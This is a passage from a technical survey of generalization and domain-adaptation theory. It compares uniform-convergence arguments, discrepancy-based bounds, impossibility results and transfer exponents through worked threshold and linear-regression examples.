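A guarantee for new data only has to show that the true error is not much *higher* than the training error. The functions in Nagarajan and Kolter's proof have the opposite gap, with a true error near zero and a high error on some data set. They acknowledged that their theorem does not apply to one-sided bounds, but added that existing techniques bound the absolute difference between the two errors. PAC-Bayes bounds, which concern an average over many functions, are usually one-sided, but Nagarajan and Kolter proved that these are also nearly vacuous in their examples.

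Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, did not find a high training error "a particularly concerning failure mode". They also showed why no argument of this type could rule out a one-sided bound. If a learner usually succeeds, the class of functions it returns when it succeeds contains only functions with low true error, so the one-sided bound holds for that class. But this is close to circular, since defining the class requires already knowing that the learner succeeds. They say it becomes a question of viewpoint whether uniform convergence explains the success or merely follows from it.

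Still, the distinction has practical value. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) point out that the textbook argument needs the inequality in one direction for the whole class, but in the other direction for only a single fixed function. Requiring both directions for the whole class is more than the argument needs, and some methods give much tighter results in the direction that must hold for the whole class.

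Dropping the absolute value helps less under distribution shift. The true function and h′ agree on every point in S and disagree on every point in T. This difference is in the harmful direction, so the sample discrepancy stays at one even without the absolute value. A one-sided statement about the target *distribution* would be true, because h′ rarely errs on it, but the developers cannot get that statement by taking a worst case over the target sample.

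### Applying uniform convergence to a stand-in

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accepted the negative result and proposed applying uniform convergence to a different function. Let h be the learned function, and let g be a surrogate that behaves like h but depends less on the details of the training set. The gap between true and training error for h is then, exactly,

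The true error of h minus its training error equals (true error of h − true error of g) + (true error of g − training error of g) + (training error of g − training error of h).

Uniform convergence is needed only for the middle bracket, and g can come from a class where it works. The rest needs other arguments.

They illustrated this with a problem whose inputs are strings of bits and whose label depends on whether more than half the bits are ones. The learner is wrong only on the mirror images of its training inputs, which are the same strings with every bit flipped. With 40 bits and 1,000 training examples, its true error is at most about one in a billion. But the mirrored training set is as probable as the original, and the learner gets practically all of it wrong, so the two-sided bound is almost one. The functions this learner can return also have a VC dimension of at least n, so they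 can fit any labels on some set of n inputs.

Negrea and colleagues built the surrogate by replacing the first k bits of every training input with random bits and averaging over the resulting classifiers. This leaves the expected true error unchanged and barely raises the training error. For 40-bit inputs, 1,000 examples and k = 20, their theorem bounds the expected gap at about 0.7 per cent. That is still millions of times the true gap, but it is a usable guarantee, which the direct approach does not provide.

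Nagarajan and Kolter had considered a similar idea for their linear example. Setting the noise weights to zero leaves a classifier with few parameters and a good bound, but they objected that this would not fully explain why the original classifier works. Negrea and colleagues in effect agree, since they describe their method as splitting the explanation into a part that comes from uniform convergence and a part that does not. In their second example, a linear regression, the second part does not shrink to zero. They also had to correct an error in that example, and the corrected result needs the same conditions as an earlier proof that used no surrogate.

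The idea extends to shifted data through the triangle inequality for disagreement rates:

Q(h≠f) ≤ Q(h≠g) + Q(g≠f).

Developers can estimate the first term on the right without labels. If they choose h and g before looking at the target sample, the estimate needs no supremum or uniform convergence. The classical bound can then cover the second term, using a smaller class that contains g and f. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, g would be the classifier with its noise weights set to zero. The smaller class would have only K adjustable weights, and its sample discrepancy would behave as in the small-class case. Constructing g this way requires knowing which coordinates carry the signal.

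### Counting only functions that fit the data

Zhou and colleagues instead kept the learned function and changed the class. They studied linear regression with noisy labels, so their setting is not strictly realizable. A few signal coordinates determine the label up to random noise of variance σ², so no predictor can have an average squared error below σ². A very large number of junk coordinates are unrelated to the label. The learner returns the interpolator with the smallest weights. It fits even the noise in the training labels, yet its true error approaches σ² as the data grow.

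Two-sided uniform convergence fails here too. For any class that contains the learner's typical outputs, the gap is at least 3σ² in the limit. The proof reverses the sign of the junk coordinates, much as Nagarajan and Kolter reversed the noise. A predictor trained on the reversed data misses the original labels by about twice the noise, so its squared error on them is 4σ², while its true error is σ². If the class is instead the set of all predictors with weights no larger than the learned ones, the two-sided gap grows without limit. Zhou and colleagues expected the one-sided gap to do the same but did not prove it, and Ebtekar and colleagues have since proved it. Bounds based only on the size of the weights therefore fail even when they are one-sided.

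Among predictors that fit the training data exactly and have weights at most α times the smallest possible size, the largest true error tends to α²σ². Neither condition is enough alone to guarantee this bound. If such a predictor has weights 10 per cent larger than the smallest possible size, its true error is at most 1.21σ² in the limit.

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extended this to linear regression with Gaussian inputs in general. With high probability, every interpolator whose weight vector has length at most B has a true error of at most about

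B² · E‖x‖² / n,

where E‖x‖² is the average squared length of an input. The constant in front tends to one, which matters because a bound that was off by even a factor of two could not show that the error approaches σ². (Zhou and colleagues note that an older general result of this form had a factor of 200,000 log³ n.) Koehler and colleagues also covered other measures of weight size, but they left non-Gaussian inputs and deep networks open.

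The random-feature model is somewhat closer to neural networks. It is a network whose first layer has random weights that stay fixed during training. Yang, Bai and Mei (2021) derived exact large-sample expressions for the worst-case gap in this model. According to Koehler and colleagues, Yang, Bai and Mei also found that standard forms of uniform convergence fail and that restricting the class to interpolators can give a non-vacuous bound. They did not show that the bound reaches the best possible error, because they allowed weights a constant factor above the minimum and compared their complicated formulas numerically.

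These successes are consistent with the earlier finding that restricting H to interpolators leaves the sample discrepancy at one. The results differ partly because of the limit on the weights, but mostly because the worst case is taken over different things. Zhou, Koehler and their colleagues bound each interpolator's error on the whole distribution, while the sample discrepancy compares functions on a particular target sample. h′ meets both of their conditions, since it has small weights and fits S perfectly, but it gets all of T wrong. Their results support shrinking the class to functions that fit the training data, provided that some argument about the target distribution replaces the worst case over the target sample. They do not use the separate information about which interpolator training selects.

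### The debate by 2026

The replies accept Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem but dispute how much follows from it. Chatterjee and Zielinski called it a strong argument against any explanation based on uniform convergence, so they turned to algorithmic stability, which measures how much the learned function changes when one training example changes. But *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) notes that standard stability bounds can also be vacuous for models that fit their training data exactly, and cites the limits of uniform convergence as evidence that no single classical mechanism will explain every case.

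Ebtekar and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that it was still unclear "after much investigation" whether uniform convergence can explain the behaviour of practical networks. They list both negative and encouraging results. Their reading seems fair, since the impossibility results concern two-sided bounds in specially built problems and the positive theorems concern linear or nearly linear models.

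Their paper also includes the textbook fact that the VC dimension of H does not change when each h in H is replaced by the function that is 1 exactly where h differs from a fixed function g. A VC bound on the gap between true and training error therefore depends on how flexible the class is, not on whether it contains a function close to the truth. The same is true of the discrepancy, because any two functions disagree on the same region before and after the replacement. Realizability removes the joint error λ from the classical bound, but it cannot lower the discrepancy, which is just as large for the new class even if that class contains no good function.

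## Proofs that part of the pessimism cannot be removed

Some of the pessimism in the classical bound is justified. If the labelled source data do not determine the labels of some target inputs, every learner risks getting those labels wrong, even when the true function belongs to H. A valid guarantee has to allow for this risk, and its size follows from a short argument.

### Two functions that the source data cannot separate

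Suppose that H contains two functions, f₁ and f₂, that agree on every source input but disagree on a fraction q of target inputs. In symbols, P(f₁≠f₂) = 0 and Q(f₁≠f₂) = q. The learner sees labelled source inputs and unlabelled target inputs. These look the same whether the true function is f₁ or f₂, so the learner returns the same function h in both cases. (A learner that makes random choices returns each h with the same probability in both.) By the triangle inequality for disagreement rates,

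q = Q(f₁≠f₂) ≤ Q(h≠f₁) + Q(h≠f₂).

The terms on the right are the target errors of h when f₁ is true and when f₂ is true, so at least one of them is q/2 or more. This holds for any h, whether or not it belongs to H, and for any sample sizes, so neither a better learner nor more data of the same kind can remove this lower bound.

Only pairs of rules that match the actual training labels matter. In the narrow-window problem, the two rules behind the discrepancy of 0.9 both label the whole source 1. If either were the true function, any learner would risk a target error of 0.45. But the training data contain both labels, and with enough data only f fits them. The discrepancy is high because it reflects a risk that exists for some other functions in H, but not for f.

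For a given f, let q be the largest target disagreement between two members of H that both match f on the source. Even with unlimited source data, no learner can guarantee a target error below q/2 for all the functions that remain possible. A learner that returns any member of H matching f on the source has a target error of at most q. The discrepancy is at least q, because its supremum includes the same pairs, and any excess over q is slack.

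The threshold problem from Dong and colleagues, with a gap in the training inputs, has both unavoidable pessimism and slack. If the true cut-off lies in the gap, the rules with cut-offs at the gap's two edges both fit the source but disagree on half the target. So q = 1/2, and the best learner's worst-case error is 1/4, which equals q/2. The discrepancy of 2/3 comes from cut-offs at −1 and 1, which disagree on a third of the source inputs, so the training labels would rule them out. The slack is therefore 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. If the true cut-off lies outside the gap, q is zero and the whole discrepancy is slack.

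Another example from Dong and colleagues has no slack. The inputs lie on a circle, H contains the straight boundaries through its centre, and the source covers the lower right quarter, where every label is 1. If the target is the upper right quarter, a vertical boundary and a horizontal one can both fit the source and disagree on every target input. Both q and the discrepancy are one, so no learner can guarantee an error below 1/2. If all the boundaries that fit the source are equally likely, the best learner's average error is 1/4. If the target is instead the upper left quarter, the discrepancy is zero, because opposite points on the circle always get opposite labels. The source and target share essentially no inputs in either case, so a lack of overlap does not by itself make a shift hard.

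With finite samples, the limit also applies to functions that differ slightly on the source. If f₁ and f₂ disagree on a fraction p of source inputs, the chance that none of m training examples falls where they disagree is (1 − p)^m. The same argument gives an average target error of at least (q/2)(1 − p)^m for one of the two. For the cut-offs 0.45 and 0.55 in the shift from full range to narrow window, p = 0.1 and q = 1, so the limit is about 0.06 with 20 examples and practically zero with 200. More data removes this part of the risk but not the part from pairs with p = 0.

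### Which assumptions guarantee success

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, used indistinguishable pairs to examine three common assumptions: covariate shift, a small discrepancy and a small joint error λ. The classical bound already implies that the last two together are enough. Ben-David and colleagues proved that covariate shift cannot replace either of them, however much labelled source data and unlabelled target data the learner has.

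Their construction for covariate shift with a small λ uses threshold rules that label an input 1 if it is below the cut-off. The source is spread evenly from 0 to 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. The target lies entirely between 0.9 and 1, where the source and target occupy alternate points of a fine grid and so never share an input. The target labels may be all 1 or all 0, and covariate shift holds either way because no input has two different labels.

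Any function's target errors in the two cases add up to 1, so the learner's error is at least 1/2 in one of them. Yet λ is small in both. If the target labels are 1, the rule that labels everything 1 is wrong only on the 20 per cent of the source between 0.7 and 0.9. If the target labels are 0, the rule with its cut-off at 0.7 is wrong only on the last 10 per cent of the source. Shrinking these intervals makes λ as small as desired.

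Neither labelling is a threshold rule, so this proof does not cover the realizable case. A simpler example shows that the conclusion still holds there. Suppose the source lies below 1/2 and the target above it. The rules with cut-offs at 1/2 and 1 both label every source input 1, but they disagree on every target input. Here λ = 0 and f belongs to H, but q = 1. Realizability and covariate shift together are therefore not enough for a guarantee.

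To show that covariate shift and a small discrepancy are not enough, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues extended the alternating grid over the whole range. Every source point has label 0, and the target points are either all 0 or all 1. The discrepancy is almost zero because any interval contains nearly equal shares of the source and target points. The learner again cannot tell the two cases apart. This result does not hold when f belongs to H, because λ is then zero and the classical bound limits the target error to the source error plus a tiny discrepancy. The earlier example with even and odd numbers used the same kind of grid but had an almost exact guarantee, because its true function was a threshold rule.

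Ben-David and colleagues describe a small discrepancy and a small λ as both necessary, which is true only in a limited sense. They proved that some problems with a large discrepancy are hopeless, so the other two assumptions cannot guarantee success by themselves. Since this doesn't show that every problem with a large discrepancy is hard, a much tighter bound could still hold for problems such as the narrow window.

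### Reweighting can help or hurt

They also examined a popular remedy, one form of which Mansour and colleagues had proposed. It weights the source examples so that the weighted sample resembles the target sample, and then trains on the weighted examples.

In the construction with a small λ, ordinary training puts the cut-off at 0.7, because that rule errs on 10 per cent of the source and the all-1 rule errs on 20 per cent. Reweighting shifts nearly all the weight to the source examples between 0.9 and 1, which have label 1, so the learner labels everything there 1. This reduces the target error from 100 per cent to almost zero if the target labels are 1, but raises it from zero to almost 100 per cent if they are 0. The training data are the same in both cases, so developers could not know whether to reweight.

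This failure requires f to lie outside H. It arises because the unweighted learner must get some training examples wrong, and the weights change which ones. If H contains f, some function in H fits every example, and reweighting with positive weights does not change which functions fit perfectly. The weights then cannot resolve the ambiguity between an indistinguishable pair of functions, since both fit the source data with any weights.

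### Overlap and the number of examples

Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, proved that even strong overlap between the source and target distributions may not be enough with samples of a realistic size. Requiring overlap seems a natural fix because the impossibility constructions keep source and target inputs apart.

They assumed that every input has at least half as much probability under the source as under the target, and that some function in H makes no errors on the target. H contains only two functions, one that labels everything 0 and one that labels everything 1. These disagree everywhere, so the discrepancy is zero, and a single labelled target example would show which of them is right. Without one, a learner that must achieve a target error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ needs s source examples and t unlabelled target inputs such that

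s + t ≥ √( (1 − 2(ε + δ)) · |X| ),

where |X| is the number of possible inputs and ε + δ is below 1/2. With a trillion possible inputs and ε = δ = 0.1, the total is about 775,000, to choose between two functions.

The square root comes from a matching problem. Suppose the source is uniform over all inputs, and half of the inputs, in no particular pattern, have label 1. The target is uniform over either the inputs labelled 1 or the inputs labelled 0. The learner has to find out which, but a target input is informative only if it also occurs in the labelled source sample. With s source examples and t target examples, the expected number of matches is st/|X|, so the learner needs roughly √|X| examples of each kind.

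The required total can remain very large even when labels are smooth. Redko and colleagues report that Ben-David and Urner proved a similar limit for inputs in a d-dimensional unit cube, where points with different labels must be at least some minimum distance apart. In the formula, (L + 1)^d replaces |X|, where L is the Lipschitz constant, which increases as the minimum distance decreases. With L = 9, d = 20 and the same ε and δ, the required total is about 7.7 billion.

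None of this survives when f belongs to H. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, gives the reason. Under Ben-David and Urner's overlap assumption, as in the earlier problem with a source twice as wide as the target,

Q(h≠f) ≤ 2 · P(h≠f)

for any h. A learner that knows a small class containing f can therefore make both errors as small as it likes. It needs no target data, and only a constant factor more source data than it would need to learn the source task itself. In Ben-David and Urner's problem the learner knows a small class that fits the target, but that class does badly on the source. They also found settings in which unlabelled target inputs can make up most of the large sample, while the number of labelled source examples returns to the usual dependence on VC dimension.

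### An objection to the worst cases

In *Adaptation Algorithm and Theory Based on Generalized Discrepancy*, Cortes, Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014) replied that these negative results concern classes with no function that does well on the training data. They noted that the best function in H has a source error of one half in Ben-David and Urner's example. They argued that adaptation cannot succeed in such cases, because the training data are the learner's only information about the labelling function.

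By the inequality above, the reply works against Ben-David and Urner's theorem. It works less well against the 2010 theorems, which Cortes and colleagues cite alongside that theorem, because some rule can fit the source perfectly or almost perfectly. When the alternating grid covers the whole range, the rule that labels everything 0 fits the source perfectly, and in the construction with a small λ, the best rule errs on an arbitrarily small share of the source. The reply does not apply to the q/2 limit, since both functions in an indistinguishable pair fit the source perfectly.

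Cortes and colleagues still agree that the discrepancy is too conservative. This is consistent with q being a real obstacle, because the discrepancy can be much larger than q.

### Making the discrepancy small by changing the representation

Domain-adversarial training, one of the methods that the classical bound inspired, is designed to reduce the discrepancy. An encoder network converts each input into a list of features, called its representation. A label classifier predicts the label from the features, and a domain classifier predicts whether the features came from the source or the target. Training adjusts the encoder so that the label classifier does well on the source and the domain classifier does badly. This lowers both the source error and the discrepancy.

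The bound now applies to a smaller class, the functions that depend on the input only through the chosen representation. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, point out that this class is a subset of the original H. Shrinking a class cannot raise the discrepancy, but it cannot lower the joint error λ either. Even if H contains f, the smaller class may contain no function that is correct on both distributions.

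*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which λ rises from zero to one. The source is uniform from −1 to 0 and the target is uniform from 1 to 2. The true function labels an input 1 if it lies between −1/2 and 3/2, so a class of intervals contains it. The representation adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both distributions become uniform from 0 to 1, so the distance between them is zero by any measure.

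But the labels no longer match. The source input −0.75 has label 0 and the target input 1.25 has label 1, yet both now have the representation 0.25. The same conflict occurs at every point, so the source and target errors of any classifier on the new representation add up to one, and a classifier that is perfect on the source is wrong on the entire target. The classical bound still holds, but only because λ is now one.

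The original data did not settle the target labels either. They fix the left end of the interval at −1/2 but show only that the right end lies beyond 0. Intervals ending at 1 and at 2 both fit the source and disagree on the whole target, so q = 1. Replacing each target input x by 2 − x, instead of x − 1, would have aligned the distributions equally well and given zero error on both. Alignment commits the learner to one labeling of the target without evidence for it.

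Johansson and colleagues' example has the same structure. The inputs lie in a square centred on zero, and the label is 1 if the vertical coordinate is positive. The source covers the upper left and lower right quadrants, and the target covers the other two. The representation keeps one coordinate and discards the other. If it keeps the vertical coordinate, the rule "vertical coordinate positive" fits the source perfectly. If it keeps the horizontal coordinate, the rule "horizontal coordinate negative" does. In both cases the source and target look identical and the training objective is zero, but the vertical rule makes no errors on the target while the horizontal rule gets every target input wrong.

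### When the proportions of the labels change

In these examples, a lucky choice of representation would have worked. But when the two labels occur in different proportions in the source and target, perfect alignment always causes errors. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Winston and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a source with 50 per cent dogs and a target with 25 per cent. If the representations have the same distribution in both, the classifier must predict "dog" equally often in both. A classifier with no source errors predicts it half the time, so it must be wrong on at least 25 per cent of the target. In general, such a classifier's target error is at least the difference between the proportions. This can happen under covariate shift with f in H, because a change in the input distribution often changes how common each label is.

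Zhao and colleagues proved a lower bound that also covers imperfect alignment and a nonzero source error:

source error + target error ≥ ½ · ( d(labels) − d(representations) )²,

provided that the difference in brackets is not negative. Each d is a Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure between zero and one of how far apart the source and target distributions are. For the cats and dogs with perfect alignment, the bound is only about 2.4 per cent, much weaker than the direct argument. In Zhao and colleagues' own interval example it is zero, because the two labels are equally common in both distributions, and they acknowledge that it is not always tight.

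They also trained domain-adversarial networks to transfer between three collections of digit images in which the ten digits occur in different proportions. In four such tasks, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than 10 iterations and then gradually fell, while source accuracy kept improving. The theory predicts this pattern when alignment is excessive. But the collections also differ in appearance, so the curves alone do not establish that the label proportions caused the decline.

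Wu and colleagues propose a weaker form of alignment that allows target features to be up to 1 + β times as dense as source features at any point, instead of requiring equal densities. For the cats and dogs, β = 0.5 is enough to permit a perfect classifier, since cats are 1.5 times as common in the target. However, any remaining source error can grow by the same factor. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) instead assumes that some representation has the same distribution in source and target within each class, and reweights the classes to correct their proportions.

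Neither remedy determines which of the two coordinates in Johansson and colleagues' square to use. Both coordinates satisfy the weaker alignment condition, because each has the same density in the source and the target. Only the vertical coordinate also has the same source and target distributions within each label, but checking that would require target labels.

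## Bounds that count only hypotheses that fit the training data

Every learner faces some risk from functions that match the truth on the source but not on the target. The classical discrepancy also counts functions that don't fit the training labels. Since 2014, researchers have proposed several smaller quantities that leave out some or all of the functions that don't fit.

The earlier threshold problems show how much each proposal helps. One distribution covers the narrow window (0.45 to 0.55), the other covers the full range (0 to 1), and either can be the source. For a rule with source error 0.01, the classical bound on target error is 0.91 in both directions. The actual target error is 0.001 when the source is narrow and 0.1 when it is wide.

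### Fixing the learned function

The disparity discrepancy fixes one function of the pair at the learned function h:

disparity(h) = sup over h′ in H of ( Q(h≠h′) − P(h≠h′) ).

When f belongs to H, it is one of the functions h′, so the target error of h is at most its source error plus disparity(h). In the threshold problems, the disparity is 0.45 even when h is f. For a rule with source error 0.01, the full bound is about 0.47 with the narrow source and 0.55 with the wide one.

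Developers can estimate the disparity without target labels, because they know h and only need to count disagreements on unlabelled inputs. Zhang and colleagues proved that this estimate approaches the true value for all h at once if the class is not too rich. They also extended the bound to more than two labels, using a margin loss that counts a prediction as partly wrong when its score barely exceeds the runner-up's.

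Their training method uses a second classifier as h′. This classifier learns to agree with the main classifier on the source and disagree with it on the target, while the encoder learns features that make this difficult. On Office-31, which contains photographs of office objects from three sources, the method averaged 88.9 per cent accuracy, against 87.7 for the best earlier method they compared. On a larger task, transfer from synthetic to real images, it reached 74.6 per cent against 70.0.

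These gains show that the disparity is a useful training objective, but not that the bound is tight. In one test, on transfer from digital SLR photographs to Amazon product pictures, the researchers trained the second classifier without adjusting the features to oppose it. The margin version of the disparity soon reached 1, which makes the bound vacuous. An ordinary network of the same type classifies 62.5 per cent of the target images correctly on this task, which has 31 classes.

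### Shrinking the set of possible truths

Cortes and colleagues restricted the other function, which stands in for the unknown true function. Their theory covers convex losses, such as squared error, and kernel methods, which predict with a weighted sum of similarities to known inputs and penalize large weights. The theory does not apply directly to the 0-1 loss.

They choose a set H″ of candidates for the true function and define the generalized discrepancy as

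max over h in H and h″ in H″ of | L_Q(h, h″) − L_w(h, f) |.

Here L_Q(h, h″) is the average loss between h and a candidate h″ on the target sample, and L_w(h, f) is a weighted loss of h on the labelled training sample. The weights can depend on h. Unlike the classical discrepancy, this definition uses the training labels.

The best choice of H″ depends on how well a single function can fit both distributions. Cortes and colleagues take the function that best fits both and find its largest error on any training input. They then include in H″ every function whose weighted training loss is within the limit set by that error. In the realizable case, the best-fitting function is f and its error is zero, so H″ contains only functions that fit every training example with positive weight. With this choice, their guarantee is never worse than the guarantee from reweighting the data to minimize the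 ordinary discrepancy. Outside the realizable case, developers do not know the right size for H″, and Cortes and colleagues suggest choosing it with a small labelled target sample.

The best weights for a given h make its weighted training loss equal to the midpoint between its largest and smallest target losses against the candidates. The midpoint can be wrong by at most half the distance between those extremes. For the absolute loss |y − y′|, the generalized discrepancy is therefore half the largest average gap, on the target sample, between two candidates. This has the same form as the unavoidable q/2 for classification. (No weights can produce the midpoint for a function that fits every training example, since its weighted loss is always zero. But a learner can minimize the midpoint directly, and the proof of the guarantee still works because the midpoint is convex in h.)

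However, the guarantee compares the returned function with the one that the same algorithm would return if it had target labels, rather than bounding the target error by the generalized discrepancy itself. At any input, the two functions' losses differ by at most a constant times √(generalized discrepancy / c), where c is the strength of the penalty on large weights. The square root turns a generalized discrepancy of 0.01 into 0.1, and dividing by √c, which is often small, loosens the bound further.

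Letting the weights vary with h is essential. With fixed weights, only one function in each compared pair has to come from H″, and the other can come from anywhere in H. If we apply this version to the 0-1 loss and the narrow-source problem, unlimited source data leave f as the only candidate, but the value is still 0.45. So restricting only one function in the pair, no matter which, removes about half of the excess.

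### Restricting both functions

The localized discrepancy restricts both. Zhang and colleagues define H_r as the set of functions in H with source error at most r, and then take

disc_r(P, Q) = sup over h, h′ in H_r of ( Q(h≠h′) − P(h≠h′) ).

Their Theorem 2 states that if r is greater than the joint error λ, then every h in H_r satisfies

target error ≤ source error + disc_r(P, Q) + λ.

The proof is the classical one, which uses h*, the function with the smallest sum of source and target error (λ). It still works with the smaller supremum if h* belongs to H_r. Requiring r > λ ensures this, because the source error of h* cannot exceed λ. With a smaller r, H_r may exclude h*, and the best remaining function may have a larger joint error. Lowering r can then reduce the discrepancy term but increase the joint-error term. Developers cannot check whether r > λ, because λ depends on target labels.

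In the realizable case the condition is easy to meet, because h* is f, which has no source error and so belongs to H_r for every r. In practice, r only has to be large enough for H_r to contain the learned function too, so developers can make r smaller as training reduces that function's error.

With the narrow source, disc_r is zero for every r up to 1/4, because any two rules in H_r differ on an interval inside the window, where the source has more probability than the target. The bound for a rule with source error 0.01 is therefore 0.01, down from 0.91. With the wide source, disc_r is 18r for r up to 0.05. At r = 0.01 it is 0.18, so the bound is 0.19, while the true error is 0.1. The bound is nearly twice the true error because the supremum comes from the pair of cut-offs 0.49 and 0.51, and the true cut-off is halfway between them.

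Another example shows how small r may have to be. The source has two equal clusters centred at −10 and 8, the target has two centred at −8 and 10, and each cluster is Gaussian with variance 1. The true cut-off is 0, in the wide gap between the clusters. Zhang and colleagues use slightly different cut-offs for the two distributions, which makes no practical difference. The ordinary discrepancy is about 0.34. Their figure of 0.68 or more is the total variation distance, and a single interval can capture only half of it.

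The reported localized discrepancy is below 0.001 for suitably small r. But at r = 0.01 it is still 0.23, because a cut-off near −7.9 is wrong on 1 per cent of the source and 24 per cent of the target. The discrepancy falls below 0.001 only when r is under about three in ten million. A learner that puts its cut-off midway between the clusters easily meets this condition, but verifying that it does would take many millions of training examples.

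Developers have only a sample of the data, so they do not know exactly which functions belong to H_r. Zhang and colleagues' Theorem 8 uses a slightly larger set, defined by training error. The theorem applies only when r exceeds a lower limit of order (d log n)/n. For threshold rules and their complements, at 95 per cent confidence, that limit is about 0.03 with 10,000 training examples and less than 0.0005 with a million.

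The larger set then includes rules with training errors up to about 0.08 and 0.0012 respectively. With the wide source, an error limit of 0.08 allows rules on both sides of the target window, so the discrepancy term is again 0.9. With a million examples, the term is about 0.02. The theorem's sampling terms also shrink with r, so its guarantee can improve faster with more data than the classical one.

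So developers can estimate the localized discrepancy from source labels and unlabelled target inputs if the class is small relative to the sample. If the class can fit any labels on the pooled inputs, the estimate is still one, for the reason given earlier for interpolators. Even with a small class, the supremum can be hard to find, and testing algorithms are designed to avoid computing it exactly.

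### Bounding target error by a power of source error

All of these bounds add a nonnegative term to the source error, so they can't show that a model does better on the target than on the source, even though the narrow source produces a tenfold improvement.

The transfer exponent replaces the sum with a power. Hanneke and Kpotufe call ρ a transfer exponent if there is a constant C such that, in the realizable case,

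Q(h≠f)^ρ ≤ C · P(h≠f) for every h in H.

If the source error is r, then the target error is at most (C·r)^(1/ρ), which goes to zero as r does. With the wide source, ρ = 1 and C = 10, and the bound of 10r is exact. In the earlier problem with a source that thins out near the boundary, ρ = 2, so the target error falls only as the square root of the source error.

The source and target need not share any inputs. In one of Hanneke and Kpotufe's examples, they lie on two spheres with the same centre but different radii, and the class contains the linear boundaries through that centre. Any two of these boundaries disagree on the same fraction of each sphere, so ρ = 1 and C = 1. Methods based on the ratio of target density to source density fail here because the ratio is infinite.

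A learner that fits n noise-free source labels has a source error of order d/n, up to a logarithmic factor, where d is the VC dimension. Its target error is therefore of order (d/n)^(1/ρ). If it also has m labelled target examples, Hanneke and Kpotufe's Theorem 3 gives

target error of order min{ (d/n)^(1/ρ), d/m }.

For example, when ρ = 2, 10,000 source labels are about as useful as 100 target labels. The algorithm achieves this rate without knowing ρ, by minimizing source error among the functions whose error on the target sample is close to the lowest possible. Because the formula takes a minimum, a learner with both samples does no better, up to constants and logarithms, than one that uses only the more informative sample.

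Hanneke and Kpotufe proved a matching lower bound for noisy labels, and their 2025 paper, *Adaptive Sample Aggregation in Transfer Learning*, uses a construction that also works without noise. Suppose two functions in H disagree on only one input, whose source probability is 1/(4n). With n source examples, the chance that the learner never sees this input is at least 3/4. If the input's target probability is (C/(4n))^(1/ρ), the transfer exponent is still ρ. By the earlier argument about indistinguishable pairs, the learner's average target error is at least 3/8 of that probability for one of the two functions. With ρ = 2, C = 1 and n = 10,000, this lower bound is about 0.002. The power 1/ρ is therefore the best possible if ρ and C are all we know about the shift.

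When ρ is below 1, source data are more useful than target data, which Hanneke and Kpotufe call super-transfer. Suppose the target is uniform from −1 to 1 with the true cut-off at 0, and the source density is 1/(4√|x|), which concentrates source inputs near the cut-off. A rule with source error r then has a target error of at most 2r², so ρ = 1/2. A source error of 0.001 therefore guarantees a target error of at most two in a million. A learner would need about a thousand labelled source examples to reach that accuracy, compared with hundreds of thousands of labelled target examples.

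The localized discrepancy does not capture this benefit, because its bound cannot fall below the source error of 0.001. Zhang and colleagues later proposed a "boosted" version that subtracts P(h≠h′)^γ instead of P(h≠h′) and raises the source error in the bound to the same power. With γ = 2, their theorem gives a bound of about 3.3r² in this example, close to the true value of 2r². But the bound requires choosing γ, and too large a value increases the discrepancy term.

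### The transfer modulus

A power law with a single constant is still only an approximation. With the narrow source, the target error of a well-trained rule is a tenth of its source error, but C has to be 1.9 to cover the worst complements in H. The bound at r = 0.01 is therefore 0.019 instead of 0.001. The transfer modulus avoids this by recording the exact relationship:

δ(r) = the largest target error of any function in H with source error at most r.

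When no function in H is perfect, Hanneke and Kpotufe use excess errors, measured relative to the best function in H for each distribution. Any theorem that bounds target error by an increasing function of source error also gives an upper bound on δ. The classical, localized and transfer-exponent bounds all have this form, as do bounds based on total variation and density ratios. The table compares the bounds for a rule with source error 0.01.

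| Bound based on | Narrow source | Wide source | Can developers estimate it without target labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical discrepancy | 0.91 | 0.91 | Yes |
| Disparity discrepancy | 0.47 | 0.55 | Yes |
| Localized discrepancy | 0.01 | 0.19 | Yes, if r > λ |
| Transfer exponent | 0.019 | 0.10 | Not in general |
| Transfer modulus | 0.001 | 0.10 | Not in general |

(The estimates marked "yes" also need a class that is small relative to the samples.)

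The modulus is the worst target error that a given source error allows, so it is tight almost by definition. It explains why transfer succeeds or fails, but developers usually cannot calculate it because its formula contains the unknown f.

Linear regression is an exception. When the best linear function is the same for source and target, the excess squared error depends only on the covariance of the inputs and how far the learned weights are from the best ones. δ(r) therefore doesn't depend on the unknown function. It is r times the largest ratio of target to source mean squared value along any direction in the input space. Unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate this ratio. If the mean squared value along one direction is a hundred times as large in the target as in the source, the excess target error can be a hundred times the excess source error.

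For classification, Hanneke and Kpotufe's paper on target data gives a computable substitute. It is the largest fraction of unlabelled target inputs on which the learned function disagrees with any function that fits the source sample about as well. With high probability f is one of these functions, so this fraction, plus a small sampling error, bounds the learned function's target error. By the triangle inequality, the fraction is at most about twice the modulus at a slightly larger r.

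This works well for the threshold problems. With 200 noise-free training examples, the rules that fit all of them have cut-offs in a gap that contains on average about 1 per cent of the source. If the learner chooses the middle of the gap, the largest disagreement is on average about 0.0005 with the narrow source and 0.05 with the wide one. Anyone with the training sample and plenty of unlabelled target inputs could calculate these figures. But in a class that can fit any labels, the largest disagreement is 1, and so is the sample discrepancy.

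Hanneke and Kpotufe use this quantity to decide whether to buy source or target labels. Their procedure spends increasing amounts on both and stops when either sample is enough to guarantee the required accuracy. The total cost is close to that of buying only the better kind, even though the procedure never estimates how source errors relate to target errors.

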